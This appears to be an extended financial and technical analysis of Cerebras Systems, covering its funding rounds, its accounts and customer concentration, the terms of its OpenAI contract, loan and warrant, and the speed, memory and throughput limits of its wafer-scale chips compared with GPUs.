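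The share price in the September 2025 round was not especially high compared with Cerebras's earlier ones. It was 19% above the company's estimate for a preferred share at the end of 2024, and 31% above what Series F investors had paid in November 2021. The valuation had roughly doubled since Series F, but much of the increase came from a larger number of shares. Sales had grown far faster, to about 17 times their 2022 level in the twelve months to September 2025.

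Part of the explanation is that investors in 2021 were paying for sales that did not yet exist. By 2025 Cerebras had those sales, but most came from a few buyers in Abu Dhabi and depended on American export policy. Investors had good reason to value that revenue less than the same amount from many customers. The price alone does not show how large a discount they applied.

Cerebras needed the money from Series G because it was using up customers' prepayments as it delivered machines and spending heavily on equipment, mainly systems for its own cloud service. Customer deposits fell by $285.9 million in 2025. Series G brought in $1,083 million after costs, and investors replaced customers as the main source of funding. With the same spending and no Series G, Cerebras would have finished the year with about $254 million in cash and securities, close to the $229 million in restricted cash that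 it couldn't freely use.

### Why the listing could wait

Cerebras withdrew its planned listing on Friday 3 October 2025, the same week it announced its Series G round. The listing would have raised an estimated $800 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), and Series G had already brought in more than that.

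Cerebras had also not updated its prospectus since September 2024. The latest figures in it showed revenue of $206 million for the twelve months to June 2024, less than half the level Cerebras had reached by the time it withdrew the filing. G42's share purchase had since collapsed, and the university was overtaking G42 as the largest customer. Cerebras would have needed to rewrite much of the document before selling shares to the public. With $1.1 billion in new money, it had no need to hurry, and it filed again in 2026.

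The CFIUS review kept Cerebras from listing in late 2024, but CFIUS closed the case six months before the company withdrew its filing, so the review does not explain why Cerebras was still private in late 2025.

### Revenue and profit from 2023 to 2025

Cerebras lost $127.2 million in 2023 on revenue of $78.7 million. Revenue grew more than sixfold over the next two years. In 2025 the company reported a net profit, its first in the years for which it gives figures, because of an accounting gain on the shares G42 never bought.

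| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | −167.5 | −310.9 |
| Operating expenses | −224.2 | −344.9 |
| Operating loss | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Loss or gain on promised shares | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| Net loss or profit | −481.6 | +237.8 |

The gain arose because Cerebras had promised to sell shares for $14.66 whatever they were worth. As their estimated value rose, the promise became more costly to keep, and accounting rules required Cerebras to record that cost as a liability. At the end of 2024:

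- Discount on each share = estimated value − agreed price = $30.56 − $14.66 = $15.90.
- Liability to G42 = 22,851,296 × $15.90 = $363.3 million.

When the agreement lapsed in April 2025, the liability disappeared and Cerebras recorded the same $363.3 million as a gain, though it received no cash. Most of the 2024 loss on promised shares was equally artificial, because it came from the same liability building up. The other $37.9 million of that loss was the discount on the shares Alpha Wave did buy.

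Without the gain, Cerebras would have lost $125.5 million in 2025. It made a profit of $309.5 million in the second quarter, when the agreement lapsed, and lost between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other three quarters.

Some accounts may give a lower profit of $87.9 million, which is the share of the $237.8 million that accounting rules assign to ordinary shareholders. The rules assign the other $150.0 million to preferred shareholders, who would have shared in any dividends. The lower figure therefore does not exclude the one-off gain.

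Cerebras also publishes an adjusted net loss, which was $75.7 million in 2025, compared with $21.8 million in 2024. The 2025 figure excludes the gain and the $49.8 million cost of paying staff in shares. Excluding the gain is sensible, but shares given to staff are a real cost to the other owners. Even the official accounts understate that cost, because many stock awards counted as an expense only once a listing became probable. If Cerebras had listed by the end of 2025, it would have recorded another $150.5 million in stock expense.

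The operating results were mixed. The operating loss grew in dollars but fell from 35% of revenue to 29%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the products and services, slipped from 42% to 39%, although it had been only 33% in 2023. The two parts of the business moved in opposite directions:

| Gross margin | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 35% | 43% |
| Cloud and other services | 61% | 30% |

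Cerebras's margin on hardware rose in 2025, but the margin on services, its fastest-growing business, halved. The main reason was the cost of data centres for the new inference service. Some of that cost comes before the sales it is meant to support, so the services margin could recover as customers fill the capacity.

### From one Abu Dhabi customer to another

Cerebras still got most of its revenue from a single customer in 2025. G42's share fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but the share from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence rose from less than 10% to 62%.

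| Revenue from | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | $65 million | $247 million | $122 million |
| The university | included below | included below | $316 million |
| All other customers | $13 million | $44 million | $71 million |

The university's purchases in 2025 were larger than Cerebras's total revenue in 2024. Without them, Cerebras's revenue would have fallen by about a third in 2025. At the end of that year, the university also accounted for 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras.

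Cerebras describes the two customers as related parties with respect to each other (page F-19), meaning they are linked by ownership, control or significant influence. Together they provided 86% of revenue in 2025, slightly more than G42 alone had a year earlier. Cerebras therefore remained about as exposed to Abu Dhabi's spending plans and American export rules as before.

Other customers' purchases rose by at least 64% in 2025, and by more if the 2024 figure excludes the university's earlier purchases. But $71 million was still small relative to the $8.1 billion valuation, which was 113 times that amount.

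Cerebras warns on page 23 of the prospectus that any "negative changes in demand" from OpenAI, G42 or the university would harm its business. Each might need less computing, buy more from a competitor or become unable to pay, and new laws could interfere with sales to any of them. Losing one would hurt Cerebras more than that customer's share of revenue suggests, because the company would still have to pay for data centre space on long leases.

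Cerebras says on page 93 that a more diversified customer base can bring greater stability over the long term. It signed OpenAI in December 2025 and agreed preliminary terms with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in March 2026.

The new contracts reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. Supplying OpenAI, an American company, from data centres in the United States does not require a licence to ship machines to the Emirates. But the contracts do less to reduce Cerebras's dependence on a few large buyers. It still expects a substantial part of its revenue to come from OpenAI, G42 and the university.

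## The OpenAI contract, loan and warrant

On 24 December 2025, between its funding rounds at valuations of $8.1 billion and $23 billion, Cerebras signed a contract to supply OpenAI with more than $20 billion of computing, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. As part of the deal, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, and Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant under which it can earn the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing.

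OpenAI and Cerebras announced the purchase on 14 January 2026 but did not disclose its price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 17 April that Cerebras had disclosed the loan in the filing for its stock market listing. Investors in a late private round normally see such terms before they buy, so the Series H investors probably knew more about the deal in January than the public did.

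### What OpenAI agreed to buy

Buyers of AI computing on this scale measure it in megawatts, the electric power that the machines draw. Cerebras sets out the main terms on pages 91 and 92 of the prospectus:

- OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of inference computing, which Cerebras expects to deliver in tranches from 2026 to 2028.
- Each tranche runs for three or four years from delivery, and OpenAI can extend it to five.
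- OpenAI has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2,000 megawatts, or 2 gigawatts.
- OpenAI pays fees as each tranche arrives and reimburses Cerebras for certain data centre costs.

The commitment is take-or-pay. The two companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models and future Cerebras hardware together.

Cerebras expects to recognise 15% of its backlog as revenue by the end of 2027, another 43% in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining 42%, or about $10 billion, after that. A four-year tranche delivered at the end of 2028 runs until the end of 2032.

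### Why the reported price doubled

In January, people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg it was worth more than $10 billion. Gardizy and Pau later reported twice that figure in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*, citing several people with knowledge of the deal. Cerebras also says "more than $20 billion" in its prospectus.

The two figures are consistent, because a deal worth more than $20 billion is also worth more than $10 billion. Both refer to 750 megawatts, so OpenAI had not enlarged its order. The January sources may have been giving a cautious minimum or left something out.

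One possible omission is the length of the contract, but counting four years instead of three would raise the price by only a third, and counting five would raise it by two-thirds. Another is the data centre costs that OpenAI reimburses, including rent, power, security and building work. Cerebras books these reimbursements as revenue, although it makes almost no profit on them. It includes them in its backlog for the first 250 megawatts but not for the other 500, because it cannot yet estimate those reliably.

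The higher figure deserves more weight because it comes from Cerebras's prospectus, for which the company is legally liable to investors. But it is a total for several years and may include some costs that Cerebras passes directly on to OpenAI.

### How big the order is

A CS-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 of them, and fewer after accounting for networking and other equipment. Later tranches may use newer machines such as the three-chip CS-4, so the figure only indicates the rough scale.

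In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The committed capacity in the OpenAI contract is 79% of that, and the full 2 gigawatts would be more than twice that of Colossus 2. Cerebras has to spread its machines over several data centres and meet a minimum size at each.

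The $20 billion purchase commitment, spread evenly over 2026 to 2032, comes to about $2.9 billion a year, or 5.6 times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025. This helps explain why investors paid more after the signing, though it is less clear that the commitment alone supports the price they paid.

- Increase in valuation, leaving out the new money = $22 billion − $8.1 billion = $13.9 billion.
- Gross profit on the contract at Cerebras's 2025 margin = 39% × $20 billion = $7.8 billion.

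Cerebras would earn that $7.8 billion over about seven years, and would have to pay for research, sales staff and administration out of it. Its margin could improve, and $20 billion is a minimum. But investors were probably also paying for sales that no one had committed to, such as similar contracts with other customers or the extra capacity under OpenAI's option. At the same price per megawatt, the full 2 gigawatts would bring in about $53 billion.

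### The bar on selling to OpenAI's rivals

Cerebras warns on page 22 of the prospectus that some of its customer agreements, including the one with OpenAI, restrict it from supporting, working with or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of those customers.

Cerebras does not identify the competitors there or give an end date for the restriction. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, would be an obvious company to name. The restriction applies only to certain products and services, so it may not be a complete ban. It is unclear whether a named company could use Cerebras machines through a cloud provider such as AWS.

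The restriction matters because very few companies could place an order as large as OpenAI's, and most of them compete with OpenAI. As evidence of demand for fast inference, Cerebras cites Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had reported annualized sales of $2.5 billion in February 2026. If Anthropic is on the list, Cerebras has closed off part of the market it describes to investors. Cerebras acknowledges that such restrictions could limit its growth and make it harder to diversify its customers.

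### The $1 billion loan

OpenAI paid out the loan in January 2026 at 6% annual interest, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. That rate was below the 8.6% average Cerebras used to value its leases at the end of 2025, which was based on its own estimate of its borrowing cost.

Cerebras has to repay the loan by the end of 2032. It repays in equal instalments over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts, and can repay early without a penalty.

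Cerebras can repay the loan in computing, hardware or services instead of cash, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid this way. That part is in effect an interest-free advance payment for what Cerebras delivers, much like the deposits that Cerebras had taken from its customers in Abu Dhabi.

Cerebras seems to expect to repay much of the loan this way. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) classed $621.3 million of the debt as current at the end of March, which normally means a company expects to settle it within a year. Equal instalments over three years would repay the loan much more slowly.

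The loan is secured, and if certain events occur, OpenAI can tell the bank holding the borrowed money to stop following Cerebras's instructions. Cerebras's restricted cash rose by $800 million in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the loan was probably still unspent at the end of March.

### The warrant and its vesting steps

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy 33,445,026 non-voting shares for $0.00001 each, or $334 in total. The shares were worth $2.98 billion at the Series H price, but OpenAI can buy them only as they vest. Cerebras lists the vesting steps on pages 85 and 86 of the prospectus.

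| Shares | Condition for vesting | Value at $89.0156 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | $397 million |
| 5,574,171 | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever comes first | $496 million |
| 23,411,518 | Cerebras supplies computing in tranches, up to the full 2 gigawatts | $2,084 million |
| 33,445,026 | All of the above | $2,977 million |

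In the first step, OpenAI received shares worth $397 million for making a secured, interest-bearing loan of $1 billion. That was generous payment for a loan, and the shares make more sense as a signing bonus for the whole contract.

The market value in the second step is based on the average share price over 30 days and counts only issued shares. The issued shares were worth about $16.3 billion at the Series H price, so the share price would have to rise to almost two and a half times that price. OpenAI can also earn the shares in this step by paying fees it already owes under the contract.

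Cerebras does not divide the delivery shares between the 750 megawatts that OpenAI must buy and the 1,250 megawatts that it may buy. If every megawatt earns the same number of shares, the committed purchase earns:

- Delivery shares = 23.4 million × 750 ÷ 2,000 = 8.8 million.
- Total with the first two steps = 8.8 million + 10.0 million = 18.8 million, or 56% of the warrant.
- Value at the Series H price = 18.8 million × $89.0156 = $1.67 billion.

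The actual figure could differ if Cerebras weighted the shares towards the early or late deliveries. The first two steps alone are worth $893 million, so the figure for a completed contract would be at least that much.

OpenAI earns the rest of the warrant shares only if it uses its option for additional capacity. When Cerebras prepared its 2025 accounts, it judged that the shares tied to the loan, the committed capacity and the $40 billion threshold would probably vest, but that those tied to the optional capacity probably would not. The $23 billion valuation appears to include most of the warrant, including several million shares that Cerebras judged OpenAI would probably not earn.

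Amazon got much less than OpenAI. In March 2026, Cerebras agreed to give AWS a warrant to buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each, a higher price than the Series H investors had paid. AWS profits only if the share price rises above $100, whereas OpenAI profits at almost any price. The difference probably reflects the size of OpenAI's order and how badly Cerebras needed a large American customer in December 2025.

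### How a warrant lowers revenue

Suppose a company sells a customer $100 of computing and gives it $8 of shares. The customer has in effect paid $92 for the computing. Accounting rules treat the shares as a discount, so the company reports revenue of $92.

Cerebras applies this rule to its customers' warrants. It values each share at what it was worth on the day it issued the warrant, which was $82.02 for both OpenAI's and G42's. When shares vest before Cerebras has supplied the computing, it records their value as an asset and then deducts that asset from revenue, bit by bit, as it makes the sales. The shares that OpenAI earned for the loan account almost exactly for the change in this asset in early 2026:

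- Value of G42's warrant at the end of 2025 = $152.4 million.
- OpenAI's loan shares = 4,459,337 × $82.02 = $365.8 million.
- Deducted from revenue in the first quarter = $2.1 million.
- Balance at the end of March = $152.4 million + $365.8 million − $2.1 million = $516.1 million.

Cerebras reported the same balance in its first-quarter results. If OpenAI earns 18.8 million shares on the committed purchase, the deduction for its warrant will be about $1.54 billion over the life of the contract. The backlog probably already reflects this deduction, because Cerebras notes on page F-32 that the warrant affected its remaining performance obligations.

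The deduction from revenue does not change with the share price. At the May 2026 listing price of $185 a share, the whole warrant was worth $6.19 billion, but Cerebras will deduct at most $2.74 billion for it. The other shareholders bear the difference through dilution.

Core revenue, Cerebras's own adjusted figure, leaves out even the smaller amount. Cerebras argues that the deduction involves no cash and is a poor guide to its prices or sales volume. Core revenue helps track what customers pay in cash, excluding reimbursed costs. But a supplier that gives away shares to win an order has cut its price, and core revenue does not reflect that cut.

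### Does the deal exaggerate demand?

AI companies and their suppliers often finance one another, which critics call circular financing. Usually, a chipmaker invests in a customer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so the chipmaker partly funds the higher sales it reports.

At Cerebras, the cash flows the other way. OpenAI lends money to its supplier and later pays it more, so Cerebras is not funding its own sales with cash. It is paying OpenAI in shares, though, and a critic could make three points about that:

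- The free shares make the computing cheaper than its official price, so the contract does not show what OpenAI would have bought at full price.
- Cerebras needs OpenAI's loan to help build the machines that OpenAI will rent, so the order does not show that Cerebras could finance such growth on its own.
- The contract pushes up the value of the shares that OpenAI receives for signing it. The whole warrant would have been worth $1.21 billion at the Series G price, against $2.98 billion at the Series H price.

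OpenAI therefore has a reason to welcome a large announced contract value, because it supports a higher Cerebras share price. Selling its Cerebras shares at that higher price would reduce OpenAI's net computing costs.

Defenders of the deal can argue that OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy the computing, and that it earns its shares only as Cerebras delivers. The first point is strong because OpenAI has to pay more than $20 billion for the committed capacity and would receive about $1.67 billion of shares, a discount of roughly 8%. That discount would not justify buying computing it didn't want. At the listing price of $185, the discount would be about 17%, and OpenAI would still be paying mostly in cash.

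Only 70% of the warrant depends on delivery of the computing. OpenAI earned 13% by making the loan, and it can earn the other 17% if Cerebras's market value rises far enough, whether or not OpenAI has received the computing by then. Cerebras ties the delivery shares to committed delivery dates on page 86, but to delivery itself on page F-31.

OpenAI's demand for the computing therefore looks real, but the $20 billion headline price overstates what it is paying. Subtracting the value of the shares gives a better basis for judging what other customers might pay. The loan is a smaller concern because it is only about 5% of the contract, and Cerebras raised the same amount from the Series H investors that month.

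### What happens if either side fails

The contract requires Cerebras to provide the capacity by set dates and keep it running to an agreed standard. If Cerebras misses the dates, or its service fails badly enough, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement (page 23 of Cerebras's prospectus).

After a cancellation, Cerebras might have to repay the loan at once, with interest, and OpenAI could take control of the money still in the bank account. Cerebras would also still owe rent on its data centres, including the $2.2 billion minimum on its Canadian lease. OpenAI could keep any shares it had already bought. The warrant expires five business days after the last purchase commitment and payment obligation end, but price would not stop OpenAI from buying all the shares that vested in January before then, since they would cost only about $45 in total.

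If OpenAI breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, it loses the right to demand immediate repayment of the loan. Cerebras would then hold up to $1 billion of OpenAI's money while it pursued what it was owed. That protection is useful early in the contract, but it is small next to a $20 billion commitment and shrinks as Cerebras repays the loan. Cerebras could try to rent the machines to other customers, but few could take so many.

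OpenAI is therefore better protected than Cerebras, because it pays only for what Cerebras delivers and its loan to Cerebras is secured. Cerebras has to commit to buildings and equipment years before it collects most of the fees. Late delivery is probably the main risk for anyone valuing Cerebras on its backlog, because it lets OpenAI out of the contract.

In its second-quarter 2026 results, Cerebras (2026) reported a backlog of $25.4 billion, slightly more than at the end of 2025. This suggests that OpenAI had not cancelled any large part of its order.

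### What OpenAI has run on the machines

Before the contract, OpenAI and Cerebras had worked together to run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, on Cerebras hardware, according to *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI* (Sen, 2026). OpenAI also made sure that the models ran on Nvidia and AMD chips, so their work together was weak evidence that OpenAI preferred Cerebras.

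Codex-Spark is better evidence that OpenAI wanted Cerebras's machines. OpenAI and Cerebras together launched the model in early 2026 for programmers who want almost immediate responses from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Cerebras says it runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI would have had little reason to build a product around the machines' main advantage, their speed, if it had only been interested in cheap shares.

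OpenAI has since run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines as well, so it no longer uses them only for a specialised coding model, although it still buys most of its computing elsewhere. Gardizy and Pau described the contract as a way for OpenAI to depend less on Nvidia. A second supplier can be worth having for that reason even if its chips handle only part of the work.

### OpenAI's early interest and Altman's shares

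Cerebras said that its team and OpenAI's had met frequently since 2017, according to Suresh (2026) in *OpenAI Partners With Cerebras For 750 MW Computing Power Deal Through 2028*. Court documents from the legal battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also show that the companies considered a partnership as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. Cerebras did not have a working product until 2019.

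Altman is also a personal investor in Cerebras, as The Decoder notes. The size of the stake is not public, and the prospectus does not list Altman among the holders of more than 5% of the shares. A smaller stake could still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, since 5% was worth about $834 million at the Series H price.

Altman had a conflict of interest because he ran OpenAI and owned shares in Cerebras. The contract very probably raised the value of those shares, but this does not mean that OpenAI overpaid. OpenAI negotiated a large discount in shares, secured its loan and kept the right to cancel if Cerebras delivers late, all at the expense of Cerebras's existing shareholders, including Altman. Still, the Series H investors had reason to treat OpenAI's order as slightly weaker evidence for Cerebras's technology than the same order from a customer whose chief executive owned no Cerebras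 shares.

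## How fast the chip is, and what limits it

The Series H investors backed a company whose main selling point is speed. Cerebras claims that its machines produce answers up to 15 times as fast as leading systems built from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips from Nvidia and AMD that do most AI computing. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers takes about a minute to do so at 164 tokens per second, the GPU speed behind that claim, and about four seconds at the 2,457 tokens per second that Cerebras reports for its own machines.

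### Why memory limits speed

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights. To write a token, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. The next token depends on this one, so the processor can't start on it early and has to fetch the weights again. Each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition, which take far less time than fetching it, so the processor mostly waits for data.

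For one user, this sets an upper limit:

- Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so the limits are:

- One Nvidia B200 = 8 terabytes per second ÷ 140 gigabytes = about 57 tokens per second.
- Cerebras's WSE-3 = 21,000 terabytes per second ÷ 140 gigabytes = 150,000 tokens per second.

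The B200 stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and is connected to it by a comparatively narrow link. The WSE-3 stores them in SRAM on the chip, next to the cores that use them. A 140-gigabyte model needs at least four wafers, but the limit stays the same because each token passes through the wafers in turn, and each wafer reads only its own part of the model.

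The WSE-3 has 2,625 times the bandwidth of a B200, but it also has about 29 times the area of a B200 package, which contains two chips. Per unit of area, the WSE-3 has about 91 times the bandwidth.

Memory is the usual bottleneck for writing tokens on other AI chips too, as Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, found in a survey of the field. Engineers have several ways to loosen it:

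- Storing each weight at 8 or 4 bits halves or quarters the data to read.
- A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, the "experts", and uses only a few groups for each token.
- In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

These methods work on GPUs as well as on wafers. They make bandwidth less of a bottleneck, which tends to shrink the wafer's advantage.

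### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives 15 times the speed

The claimed speed-up of 15 comes from Llama-3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The gap between 2,625 and 15 has two parts, because Cerebras falls far short of its limit while GPU services exceed the limit for a single GPU:

- Cerebras = 2,457 ÷ 150,000 = 1.6% of its limit, or one sixty-first.
- Fastest GPU service = 164 ÷ 57 = 2.9 times the limit of one B200.
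- Speed-up = 2,625 ÷ 61 ÷ 2.9 = about 15.

A GPU service can exceed the one-chip limit by using several chips. If it splits every layer of the model among eight B200s, each reads an eighth of the weights in parallel, and the limit rises to about 457 tokens per second. The GPUs have to exchange partial results, which reduces the gain. The service may also have stored each weight in fewer bits or used speculative decoding. Cerebras does not identify the GPUs behind the figure.

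For Cerebras, reading the weights should take less than 7 of the 407 microseconds that each token takes. One reason a token takes so much longer is that it cannot use the whole chip at once. The WSE-3 has about 900,000 cores with 48 kilobytes of memory each, and the 21 petabytes per second is the total when they all read their own memory together. But a model's layers run in order, because each layer needs the results of the previous one. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft, describes running a small model on a CS-3 with each layer in a square of 256 by 256 cores, about 7% of the wafer. While those cores work on one user's token, the rest of the wafer can only be used for other users' tokens.

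Communication takes up more of the time. Within a layer, each core calculates part of the answer, and the cores must add up their parts before the next layer can start. Each core connects only to its four immediate neighbours (Belli and De Sensi, 2026, *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*), so data crosses the chip one core at a time. He and colleagues used a grid of 762 by 1,172 cores, which takes more than 1,900 steps to cross from corner to corner. Getting a decision from the ordinary computer that controls the wafer is slower still. It takes about 7,000 clock cycles, roughly two to three and a half times as long as the calculation step it interrupts.

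The chip does much better on work that needs little long-distance communication. Belli and De Sensi tested a calculation from physics simulation in which each point on a grid depends only on the points around it. The WSE-3 ran it up to 342 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. The GPU is old and the calculation has little to do with language models, but the result suggests that the chip can deliver its bandwidth in practice and that language models are not well suited to using all of it.

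Arithmetic is a minor cost for a single user. It becomes a major one when many people share the machine.

### What the tests found

Independent tests support a large speed lead for Cerebras, though usually well below 15 times. The table gives tokens per second for one user.

| Model | Test | Cerebras | GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Artificial Analysis, May 2025, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | over 2,500 | about 1,000 | 2.5 |
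| Llama-3.3 70B | Company figure, April 2026, four large clouds | 2,457 | 62 to 164 | 15 to 40 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Company figure, April 2026, four large clouds | 1,735 | 241 to 458 | 3.8 to 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | He and colleagues, Nvidia H200 GPUs | 2,163 | 355 | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | He and colleagues, Nvidia H200 GPUs | 2,770 | 393 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | He and colleagues, partly projected | 1,085 | 243 | 4.5 |
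| gpt-oss-120B | He and colleagues, partly projected | 1,647 | 276 | 6.0 |

Only the GPU results in Cerebras's speed comparison are independent. Cerebras measured its own speed on 14 April 2026 and compared it with GPU results that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, published the same day. Both tests used prompts of 10,000 tokens.

A paper by He et al. provides a check on Cerebras's reported speed. The researchers wrote their own software for the CS-3, timed the parts of each model on the machine and combined the timings. They had only two wafers to test the two larger models on, so they projected the speed of the full set-up. Their figure for gpt-oss-120B, 1,647 tokens per second, is within about 5% of the 1,735 that Cerebras reports, although they used shorter prompts. There is little reason to doubt the company's figure.

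The choice of competitor matters more. The H200 is a generation older than the B200 and has about 60% of its memory bandwidth. If GPU speed rose in proportion to bandwidth, Cerebras's lead on gpt-oss-120B would fall from 6.0 times to about 3.6 times, close to the 3.8 times in Cerebras's comparison with the fastest of the four clouds.

Llama-3.3 70B probably gives such a high ratio because it uses all its weights for every token, which suits a chip with very high bandwidth. gpt-oss-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 120 billion weights for each token. At 4 bits each, that is about 2.6 gigabytes to read, so even one B200 could in theory generate about 3,100 tokens per second. The fastest large cloud reached 458, so memory bandwidth was no longer the main limit on the GPUs for this model.

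Most of the largest models now use mixtures of experts, and for them a speed lead of 2.5 to 7 times is a better estimate than 15 times. That is still a big difference for someone waiting for an answer, and enough to support a premium product.

### How much fits on a wafer

The WSE-3 has limited room for its fast memory, SRAM, which takes up more space per bit than HBM. SRAM normally uses six transistors to store each bit, while HBM uses one transistor and a capacitor. A WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, while a single B200 has about 180 gigabytes of HBM on a package with one twenty-ninth of the silicon.

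A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes:

- Wafers needed = 1,000 ÷ 44 = 22.7, so at least 23.
- B200s needed = 1,000 ÷ 180 = 5.6, so at least 6.

Cerebras gives a power figure of 27 kilowatts for each CS-3, so the 23 machines holding one copy of the model would draw up to 621 kilowatts.

These minimums leave no room for working memory. As a model reads and writes, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time. Engineers call this store the KV cache. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model it takes:

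- Bytes per token = 2 sets × 80 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680.
- A text of 131,072 tokens = 327,680 × 131,072 = 42.9 gigabytes.

Patel and Singh give the same total. One user with a very long document could therefore fill almost an entire wafer.

Each core needs memory for its program too, and the software of He and colleagues keeps a complete copy of the instructions in every core's 48 kilobytes. Their set-up needed eight wafers for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights alone would fit on two, and four for gpt-oss-20B, whose weights would fit on one. Cerebras's own software may pack models more tightly, but 23 wafers is clearly optimistic for a trillion weights.

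Later versions of the chip have done little to relieve the memory shortage. The first had 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third 44. *Ouroboros* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different wafer of the same size that holds only 54 gigabytes of SRAM, even though it was designed to fit as much as possible. A large increase would probably require either denser memory or a second, slower store off the chip, which would lose some speed.

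### Flaws, power and heat

Cerebras can shut down faulty cores and route data around them with little loss of capacity because each core is only about 0.05 square millimetres, so a flaw usually disables just one. The wafer has roughly 970,000 physical cores, and the company enables about 900,000 of them. A hundred scattered flaws would use up only a small fraction of the 70,000 spares, and the enabled cores would still appear to software as a complete rectangular grid.

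The software of He and colleagues cannot detect or recover from a core that breaks while a model is running. If Cerebras's own software had the same weakness, one broken core could interrupt service for everyone whose requests were on that wafer.

Supplying power was one of the hardest problems for the early company. The wafer's 27 kilowatts work out to about 0.6 watts per square millimetre, much the same as in a large GPU. But chips run at around one volt, so a wafer needs more than 20,000 amperes. Cerebras delivers this current evenly across the wafer's surface, because sending it in from the edges would waste power as heat and leave the middle with too little.

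Cooling has to be even as well. Water warms up as it flows across the wafer, so the far side would run hotter. Silicon and circuit boards also expand by different amounts as they heat, which can crack a chip the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras developed its own cooling system, along with packaging materials that tolerate the movement. It has delivered working systems since 2020, so these problems are no longer much reason to doubt the technology.

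### Serving many users at once

A provider's costs depend on the total number of tokens its machines produce for all users, and GPUs are much better on this measure. Once a GPU has fetched a weight, it can use it for many users at the same time, which is called batching. Each extra user requires more arithmetic, for which GPUs have plenty of spare capacity, but hardly any more fetching of weights.

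The wafer runs out of spare arithmetic much sooner. Cerebras has published both figures for the CS-4, whose three wafers can perform 750 million billion operations and read 129.6 million billion bytes per second:

- Operations available for each byte read = 750 ÷ 129.6 = about 6.

With 16-bit weights, serving one user takes about one operation per byte read from memory. In theory, arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit on Cerebras's chip at a batch of about six users. Recent Nvidia GPUs can perform 200 to 300 operations per byte, so their batches can be far larger before arithmetic limits them.

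He and colleagues compared total output for gpt-oss-120B on eight CS-3s and 160 H200s, which have similar combined power ratings. Dividing total output by the speed per user gives the number of users served at once.

| Set-up | Tokens per second, each user | Users at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3s, set for speed | 1,647 | about 35 | 58,305 | 0.270 |
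| H200s, set for speed | 276 | 20 | 5,523 | 0.027 |
| CS-3s, set for total output | 564 | about 280 | 158,701 | 0.73 |
| H200s, set for total output | 107 | about 1,280 | 137,536 | 0.67 |

The wafers produced ten times as many tokens as the GPUs for the same energy when both were set for speed, but only about 10% more when both were set for total output. On another of the four models, Qwen3.5-35B, the GPUs were nearly twice as efficient.

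The comparison probably favors Cerebras. In the fast setting, eight GPUs serve a single user, though they could serve several more with little loss of speed. In the other setting, each GPU serves only eight users, while providers that want cheap tokens often run much larger batches. But He and colleagues also assumed that GPU output grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, which favors the GPUs. The energy figures are based on the machines' power ratings, not on measured consumption.

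The wafer's total output depends heavily on software. Older academic software produced 2,843 tokens per second in total for gpt-oss-120B, and the new system produced 56 times as many. The older software fixed each batch in advance, so a user with a short answer kept a place until the longest answer was finished. At a batch size of eight, this wasted 45% to 68% of the computation. The new system lets new users in as others finish, which added less than 10% to the time per token on the models that allowed a direct comparison.

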